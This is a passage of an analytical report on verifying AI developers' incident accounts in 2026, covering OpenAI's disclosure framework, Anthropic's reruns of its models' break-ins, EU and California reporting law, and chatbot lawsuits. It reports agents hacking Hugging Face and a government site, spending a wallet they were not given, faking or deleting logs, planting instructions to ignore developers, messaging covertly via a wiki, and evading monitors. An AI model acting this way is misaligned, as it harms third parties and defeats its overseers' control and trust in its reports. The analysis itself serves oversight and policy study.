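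Both claims draw attention to missing safeguards. Outsiders cannot test either claim, because OpenAI never released the model that was mainly responsible and has quarantined its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. Even if the hundredfold figure is right, a prompt that suppresses a behaviour may not remove the model's underlying tendency towards it.

Jeffrey Ladish, an outside researcher whose organisation Palisade Research studies the motivations of AI agents, drew a more worrying conclusion from the published report. Agents had also cheated on tasks unrelated to security, including one involving a protein database and one involving a spreadsheet. Ladish told Reuters that this was more concerning than cheating confined to one kind of task. A model told to break into things in a security test could have misunderstood the scope of the test, but that would not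 explain cheating on a spreadsheet task.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework and its 19 cases

OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face attack quiet, because Hugging Face had announced a breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Developers have more choice about whether to disclose smaller incidents. After researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also been writing to a German wiki, OpenAI said that it had not disclosed this itself because it had considered the case similar to misalignment it had already described. In the same statement, printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it conceded that its disclosure practices needed to expand and promised a framework.

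The framework, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, appeared on 16 September with reports on six cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment staff then review and place on one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI undertakes to publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
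| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Later than the other two |

An employee who wants to disclose an incident and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security concerns and legal obligations can delay the details.

The deadlines cannot help until somebody notices an incident, and OpenAI has often been slow to notice. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 cases OpenAI had published by 16 October dated from May or June. The four it added that week all happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. The framework also allows the most time for complex cases involving third parties, often the cases outsiders have most reason to check.

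Several of the first six cases involved concealment. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found models trying to hide mistakes and inventing missing historical data. An unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra put instructions to ignore developer messages into the summaries it used to continue long tasks, and OpenAI found 27 of these summaries. A count is more informative than a striking quotation, but readers also need to know how many summaries OpenAI searched.

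The cases published in October included quotations directly relevant to the models' intent. In one, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment for a task. It first questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that because the wallet was public, the "funds could be stolen anytime", and later that they were "effectively abandoned". In another case, which OpenAI marked as critical, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although it had questioned several times in its reasoning whether this was ethical.

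The quotations support OpenAI's classification of both cases as misalignment, because each model raised an objection before overriding it. An outsider could also compare the wallet case to the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in Mythos 5, since the model's quoted arguments all led to the conclusion that it could spend someone else's money. But a few quotations cannot show whether the model also considered good reasons to stop. Readers also could not ask the operator of the government website for its records, because OpenAI did not name the site and did not immediately respond when Forlini asked.

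The hospital case also gives outsiders a clue about the cause. An automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, so it did not consistently penalise the intrusion. In September the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had argued that OpenAI's agents learned to cheat because scoring programs rewarded cheating they failed to detect. The hospital case shows how that could happen, but not that this grader's marks changed the model's later behaviour.

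OpenAI attributed the first six cases to inadequate security controls and to models that had advanced faster than it expected. Many security experts put more weight on the controls and argue that basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. They may be right, but better controls would only have stopped the models from succeeding. The lack of such controls does not explain why a model tried to use a wallet after doubting that it was allowed to.

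Readers also have to rely on OpenAI's ranking of the incidents. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 6 October that the company would disclose more cases, but none as severe as those already public. Within ten days, OpenAI had published two more cases that it marked as critical. Altman's statement could still be true, since the Hugging Face attack was worse, but nobody outside the company could have checked it when he made it.

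### Anthropic's accounts of July and September 2026

As described earlier, in July Anthropic mainly blamed an operational failure for its models' break-ins, and in September it found misalignment. Its explanation changed gradually. In a 31 August post quoted by TechSpot, the company still referred to a "failure of operational security" but added that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

| Subject | July report | September assessment |
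|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Believed that the internet was simulated | Reasoned in a biased way, and its stated belief may not have been genuine |
| Opus 4.7 | Knew that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | Made the same assumption, and recklessly failed to check it |
| Internal research model | Stopped when it realised its target was real | Stopped, but possibly by luck |
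| Newer models | May respond more appropriately | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do better than Mythos 5 but still misbehave |
| Number of incidents | Three | Four |

An outsider could have anticipated part of the September conclusion from the July report. In it, Anthropic quoted Mythos 5's reasoning that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". The model then talked itself out of this concern. It did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic noted that a human participant would probably have realised this was no longer just an exercise, but still described the models' false belief as arguably reasonable. A sceptical reader could have used the same facts to disagree.

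That reader could not have shown how little the belief affected what Mythos 5 did, which Anthropic established only through the later reruns.

Anthropic also gave other Claude models the same transcript, up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and recorded what each did next. Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of attempts. Most of the others declined in 53% to 67%, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined every time. This variation suggests that the misleading prompt and the open internet connection do not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. However, the test covered only one step, and the other models were continuing a run they had not begun.

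Whether Opus 4.7 knew its target was real made little difference in the new experiments. It acted against the company's systems in about 69% of reruns, and in about 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A more forceful prohibition in a user message reduced the rate to zero.

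Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have acted believing it had permission, which looks more like negligence than defiance. It questioned that belief in only 1.5% of reruns. But when investigators asked who had authorised the attack and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

The July report treated the internal research model as a hopeful sign because it was the newest of the three and the only one to stop by itself. In the reruns described earlier, it usually carried on, which weakened that interpretation. Its reasoning was also biased. While deciding whether the internet was real, the model classified 31% of its observations as signs of a real system. A separate copy that saw the same observations one at a time classified 66% that way. When investigators asked the model about this, every answer at least partly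 acknowledged the bias.

Anthropic also looked for mismatches between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal activity, using a tool that describes that activity in words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own. Outsiders cannot repeat this analysis because they do not have the model's weights.

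An outsider could also use the September assessment to argue for a milder conclusion than Anthropic's. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 correctly judged that a website or application was fake and used this to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. Perhaps it carried this habit into a situation where the assumption was wrong. But the habit cannot have been overwhelming, since separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence as real. The habit would also not excuse the model's failure to run systematic checks during a very long attack.

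Outsiders can only partly check Anthropic's finding that its models never tried to conceal their actions. The four incidents involved seven runs, and Anthropic has released the transcript of one, the Mythos 5 run. Anyone can search that transcript for deleted records or false reports, but they have to trust the company about the other six runs.

The finding is also limited to those four incidents and does not cover the UK AI Security Institute's incident. Anthropic made only a preliminary assessment of the last of the four it found, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. That model had broken its own target by accident and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. Anthropic is less concerned about this case, largely because the model tried to give up.

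### The case for and against voluntary disclosure

Developers can disclose incidents quickly. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, found three incidents the next day and published its report on 30 July. OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it. But publishing quickly can make a report less accurate. Anthropic later said that, because it wanted to publish promptly, it had done only limited early analysis of what the models believed and had relied on an automated search that missed a fourth incident.

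Developers also sometimes publish damaging facts that outsiders would struggle to discover. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its task. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misalignment. OpenAI admitted that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

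Developers have little reason to invent admissions like these, so outsiders can give them more weight than claims that clear the developer. But an admission can still be convenient for the developer, because a training mistake it has since corrected worries customers less than a tendency in its model that it cannot explain.

The main argument against relying on voluntary disclosure is that the developer decides what counts as an incident and how hard to look for one. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies had to add to their first accounts. OpenAI told ITPro that it was prioritising its review by the type and severity of impact on third parties. That is sensible for limiting harm, but it could leave out harmless events that reveal a lot about a model's intent, such as a failed attempt to deceive someone.

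Anthropic has been fairly open about how it searched. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. These figures help outsiders interpret the result, because a short list of incidents means little if the company barely looked. But the search depended on an AI reviewer, and such reviewers can be misled. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% after Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript.

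The developer also chooses what to call an incident. For the first month, Anthropic called what Mythos 5 had done an operational failure. The July report contained enough detail for readers to question that label, but anyone who relied on the company's summary would have formed a much milder view of the model than Anthropic held in September.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was disclosing incidents voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards for doing so. He hoped OpenAI's framework would help shape regulation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover these incidents and that expanding them would be a more durable solution. Until then, OpenAI can change its framework or stop following it at any time.

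## Mandatory incident reports in the EU and US states

When disclosure is voluntary, the developer also decides whom to tell and when. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI knew for a month that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal before it told the government, which it did by writing to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

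Reporting laws take some of these decisions away from developers. The EU and California have such laws in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report these events. Under all four laws, developers report to a government office rather than the public, so outsiders have to rely on that office to check the reports.

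### Two separate duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for AI systems in sensitive uses and another for the most powerful models. Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Of the two, only Article 55 could cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins of 2026, because they involved general-purpose models in the companies' own tests.

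The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and gave August 2026 as the start date (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). That date may not hold, because two months later the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. One provision of Article 73 would help anyone investigating a model's intent. A provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters because a developer that retrains a model straight after an incident may destroy the only means of rerunning the incident.

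The Act's definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

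DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. But the definition clearly depends on harm, not on the model's intent. A malfunction that injures someone counts even if the model intended nothing, while an agent's failed attempt at an elaborate deception does not. The existence of an EU report is therefore not evidence for or against intent by the model.

### Deadlines and contents of an EU report

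Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it.

| Harm | Time allowed for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
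| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks. It must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

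In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. Its fields follow the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, and the code calls for the following information:

- when the incident began and ended
- what harm resulted and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved, with a description of the evidence for its involvement
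- what the developer has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do
- a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed
- related patterns that the developer has noticed, such as near misses.

A developer would use the root cause analysis to explain why its model acted as it did. The code allows the developer to leave this analysis out of the initial report, which seems sensible, since Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins lasted less than two months. The developer must also put any revised explanation in writing in the later reports.

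However, the developer writes the analysis itself, and it must describe its evidence but need not attach the transcripts. If Anthropic had filled in this form in July 2026, it would presumably have given the misconfigured test as the root cause. The AI Office would have received a more orderly version of the public account, but no better way to check it.

### Whether the EU duty covered Hugging Face and the German wiki

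The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. Fischer and Presta write that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover it, and they link in support to a legal analysis, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). But Bastians and Herbosch treat the attack as reportable and warn that future ones may not be.

The best argument that OpenAI had to report is that the voluntary code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Non-binding guidance from the Commission also treats such breaches as serious incidents. But Article 3(49) does not list them, and neither the code nor the guidance can add a new kind of harm to the Act. Anyone relying on the Act alone would have to show that breaking into a company's servers and taking its data seriously harmed property or infringed fundamental rights.

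Another problem is that the duties in Article 55 begin once a developer places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the attack. But it had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, so the duty to report could rest on that model's share of the attack. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting.

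This gap matters because outsiders cannot rerun the models that developers use internally. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect these models to be more capable than the public ones in most cases, and to have fewer safeguards in some.

OpenAI's agents used the dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another for two months, making roughly 18,000 posts. They stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web concludes that behaviour like this has no obvious reporting deadline, which seems right. Yet agents that communicate for weeks through an unapproved channel could reveal more about their dispositions than many accidents that hurt someone.

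OpenAI's EU report on the Hugging Face incident still arguably should have mentioned the wiki if the company knew about it when it filed. Under the code, such reports should include patterns connected to a serious incident. Only OpenAI and the Commission know whether the report mentioned the wiki.

### What the Commission has revealed about OpenAI's reports

OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September 2026. Two days later Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web, citing Reuters, took this to be a report about the wiki. On 18 September, however, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki.

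The accounts could both be accurate if Regnier was answering a question about the wiki but referring to the report on Hugging Face. In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he mentions a report from OpenAI without specifying which incident it concerned. Alternatively, one of the news organisations may be mistaken. Outsiders cannot settle the matter by looking at the report, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident at all.

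Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent the report. The Act requires a report without undue delay, and the wiki incident happened in the spring, so outsiders need the date to judge whether the company complied. The Commission also declined to say which model versions are available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether Article 55 applied to the models involved.

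The Commission sometimes confirms whether a report exists. A spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that the company could not confirm the attempted exploit. If OpenAI's account is correct, there was probably nothing to report.

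Regnier's only comments on the contents of incident reports were that they were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the remedial measures they planned. His comments suggest that somebody at the Commission is reading the reports closely, but they don't show whether the Commission accepts OpenAI's explanation of its agents' behaviour.

In October the Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests addressed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Monitoring records could bear on a model's intent, but none of these topics directly concerns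 intent. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all.

### California's definition of a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Outsiders may not know which companies qualify. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers.

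A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident. The definition in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer's loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
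- a model deceives its own developer, under conditions set out below.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

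Deception of the developer is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no actual harm, and the only kind for which the developer's duty to report depends partly on the model's purpose. An incident must meet all five conditions in the definition.

| Condition | Hugging Face attack | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| The model used "deceptive techniques" | Probably met, since some agents deleted or altered records | Unclear, since an unapproved channel is not necessarily a hidden one |
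| It used them against its developer | Probably met, since the records were OpenAI's | Met only if the agents were hiding from OpenAI |
| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Disputable, since the agents may have wanted only to fool the scoring program | Unclear without the agents' reasoning |
| It was outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Probably met, since the test measured hacking | Probably met, since OpenAI called the behaviour misalignment |
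| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Very doubtful |

Arnold and Llerena examined the Hugging Face attack in July. They thought the agents might have used deception, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August has since found that some models deleted or altered records of their actions, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR found agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

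The condition about subverting controls is harder to judge because it concerns the agents' purpose. If METR and Redwood are right, the agents were mainly trying to trick the scoring program. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a scoring program measures performance and is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. The opposing lawyer could reply that any program that checks whether a model cheated is a control. The agents also broke through their network restrictions, which certainly were controls, but they seem to have done so by exploiting a software flaw rather than by deceiving anyone.

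The last condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. However, the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the law lists as routes to catastrophe. The condition also concerns an increase in risk, so the damage need not have happened. But as Arnold and Llerena observe, most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions. If any such increase were enough to meet the condition, it would exclude very little.

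### The view that US laws did not cover these events

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither was quoted naming a condition that the attack failed to meet. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its finding about altered records.

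Some of the reporting on this question leaves out the part of the law that matters most, which covers deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes reportable incidents as those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The California State Assembly's background paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists only death, injury and damage above $1 billion.

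The law excludes an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. This is narrower than KQED's description, which is that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena also think the attack arguably fell outside the exclusion.

The officials may still be right about the outcome, because of the condition about catastrophic risk. The law's text leaves open whether it covers the Hugging Face attack. The view that SB 53 did not apply is much stronger for the German wiki. Showing that it did apply would take evidence that the agents had chosen the site to escape OpenAI's monitoring, and an argument connecting their messages to a possible catastrophe.

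Federal anti-hacking law does not fill the gap. Fischer and Presta note that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and that no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself.

The deception category is also circular. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reporting is meant to produce information, so the law should not demand that information before a report is due. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models around 20 July, so SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen around 4 August, three weeks before OpenAI's technical report. A company deciding honestly by that date might not have known whether its agents had been deceptive.

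A less honest company could take advantage of this. It decides privately whether it must report an incident, and that decision depends on its own explanation of the model's behaviour. It may have to tell the state if the model was hiding something, but may have nothing to report if the model was confused and so deceived nobody. The law therefore gives developers another reason to prefer the innocent explanation in the cases where outsiders would most like to check it.

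New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will not change this. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but Arnold and Llerena report that they define a critical safety incident identically. A developer will have even less time to discover whether its model was deceptive. SB 315 also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits may help outsiders more than the shorter deadline, because an auditor might find incidents that the company had decided it did not need to report.

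OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked the state in August to strengthen the law. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations.

### What a California report contains and who may read it

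A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting mechanism, in the text that the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, asks for only four things:

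- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer's explanation of why an incident qualifies for reporting could be revealing. A developer that reported deception would have to explain why it thought its model had deceived it, which would amount to an admission about the model's intent. Developers have little reason to admit this falsely, so the admission would be strong evidence. But the law doesn't require reports to include a root cause analysis, the prompt or any part of the transcript.

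SB 53 doesn't require corrections either. A developer that learns more after filing "may" submit an amended report. If Anthropic had reported its break-ins to the state in July, it wouldn't have had to amend that report when it changed its explanation in September. The EU code would have required a signatory to update its report.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, as Hugging Face could have done in July. The office must review developers' reports but can ignore the public's. An outsider who reports deception must also explain why the event qualifies, usually without having seen the model's reasoning or the developer's logs. Still, a victim's report could alert the office to an incident that the developer had not disclosed.

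SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so journalists cannot get them through records requests. The attorney general or the office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Large frontier developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could cover unreleased models like the one in the Hugging Face attack, but the public cannot request them either.

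From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law doesn't require the report to give a separate figure for deception. If it did include one, even a single incident would show that a developer or a member of the public had told the state that a model deceived its developer.

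A count of zero reports would be almost useless as evidence, because outsiders would see the same count if there had been no incidents, if all incidents had fallen below the threshold, or if developers had ignored the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### False statements and whistleblowers

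SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, may not make such statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks either. The attorney general can go to court to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, according to another law firm, O’Melveny.

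This gives outsiders slightly more reason to trust what developers publish. But many claims about a model's intent fall outside the ban. For example, "Our model believed that the company was part of the exercise" describes one incident, and a court might not regard it as a statement about catastrophic risk. The law also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably protect an early explanation like Anthropic's in July. The attorney general would also need the transcripts to prove that a statement about a model's reasoning was false.

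Employees may have seen those transcripts. LawAI explains that SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the authorities, including a misleading public statement or a failure to report an incident. Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even when their employer has broken no law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the board about reports and responses every quarter.

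An employee who had read a model's reasoning and knew that the company's public account misrepresented it would be an unusually good source. However, the law protects employees only when they disclose to the authorities or within the company, not to a journalist or the public. It also does not protect contractors, who do much of the testing in which models misbehave. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers far too small to deter companies of this size, although the employee can also sue for damages.

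### Reasons for keeping reports confidential

The most important argument for confidentiality here is that it encourages candour. A developer that expects to see its report in a newspaper or a lawsuit will have its lawyers write it, and will admit as little as possible about its model's goals. The Commission tries to reduce this worry by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate some reports, so that nobody suffers for looking for problems.

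The events of 2026 count somewhat against this argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic both published damaging details without a promise of confidentiality. But they could choose which details to publish, and a mandatory report is supposed to cover the rest. Arnold and Llerena also warn that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

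Security is a good reason for some secrecy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and describing it publicly before it was fixed would have helped criminals. That justifies delaying the technical details, but not permanently withholding the developer's explanation. Trade secrets are also a concern because a full transcript can reveal a company's internal tools and training methods, though redaction can address much of this.

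Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including in reports under Article 55. It also allows the Commission to share information with non-EU governments that have signed confidentiality agreements, so a US agency could in principle learn more about an American company from the Commission than from California.

Secrecy reduces accuracy as well as openness, because outsiders can't read and question a confidential report. Arnold and Llerena point out that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack came from people outside government who had read the public accounts, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

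### When a regulator can check an explanation

A regulator that receives only a written report is in much the same position as a careful reader of a developer's blog post. An official could have doubted Anthropic's July account, but only rerunning the model could show what was wrong with it. A confidential report can therefore support a claim about intent only if the regulator can demand logs and test the model.

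Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations of a model under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). For an evaluation, the office can ask for access to the model and appoint independent experts to do the work.

| | EU AI Office | California Office of Emergency Services |
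|---|---|---|
| Updates after the initial report | Every four weeks, then a final report, for those who signed the code | Optional |
| Demand documents and logs | Yes | No such power in SB 53's reporting section |
| Test the model | Yes | No such power in that section |
| Require changes | Yes, and in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No clear power |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, through the attorney general |
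| What the public receives | What the Commission chooses to reveal | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |

The EU can also fine developers that supply incomplete information, The Next Web reports. A company that answered a request about an incident with a selected transcript would risk a fine if the office could discover what it had left out.

The AI Office's only publicly known step in these cases so far is its October information requests, and Virkkunen did not announce an evaluation of the models. Evaluating the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack could be difficult anyway, because OpenAI has quarantined it and could argue that the office's powers over general-purpose models, like the duty to report, don't cover a model the company never placed on the market.

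Martino Lena points out that developers make many judgements that affect a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing requires them to disclose that these were decisions. For an incident report, the equivalent judgements would be how many transcripts to search and which copies of a model to rerun. An official who receives only the results may not know which other tests to ask for. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would help with this.

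California has much weaker means of checking companies' accounts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their own risks while enabling the government to verify their claims. For incidents, the law relies far more on trust than on verification. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and that may produce better evidence than any report under SB 53.

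Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would cover the German wiki without anyone first having to decide what the agents intended. The brief also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, which neither the EU nor California requires, and for rules on which data developers must preserve. Without such rules, a regulator with the power to demand logs may find that the developer has already deleted them.

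## Chat logs disclosed in lawsuits

A court can order a developer to hand over records that California's reporting office has no clear power to demand. Since 2025, people who blame chatbots for deaths and other harms have filed a growing number of lawsuits, many against OpenAI. Their main evidence is usually the chatbot conversations. The public has so far read only parts of these, though the lawyers on both sides may eventually read them in full.

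### How private conversations become public

A family usually starts with the user's own copy of the chats. The ChatGPT app lists past conversations, and users can download their data. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His father searched his phone for an explanation and found the conversations in the app, the Oman Observer reports. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers write that OpenAI's role would otherwise "have remained hidden forever". This suggests an unintended selection effect. If a family can't unlock the phone, or the user deleted the chats, they may never learn that they had grounds to sue.

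The public first reads parts of the conversations in the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. The plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote, and no court has tested their claims at that point. In the next stage, discovery, each side can require the other to hand over relevant records, which can include a company's emails and test results as well as the chats. But these records go to the opposing lawyers, often under a protective order that limits who may read them and for what purpose.

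A party that files chat logs with the court can ask the judge to seal them, which would keep them out of the public file. Outsiders may then have to wait until lawyers show the logs to a jury as exhibits, which may never happen if the parties settle first.

### Raine v. OpenAI

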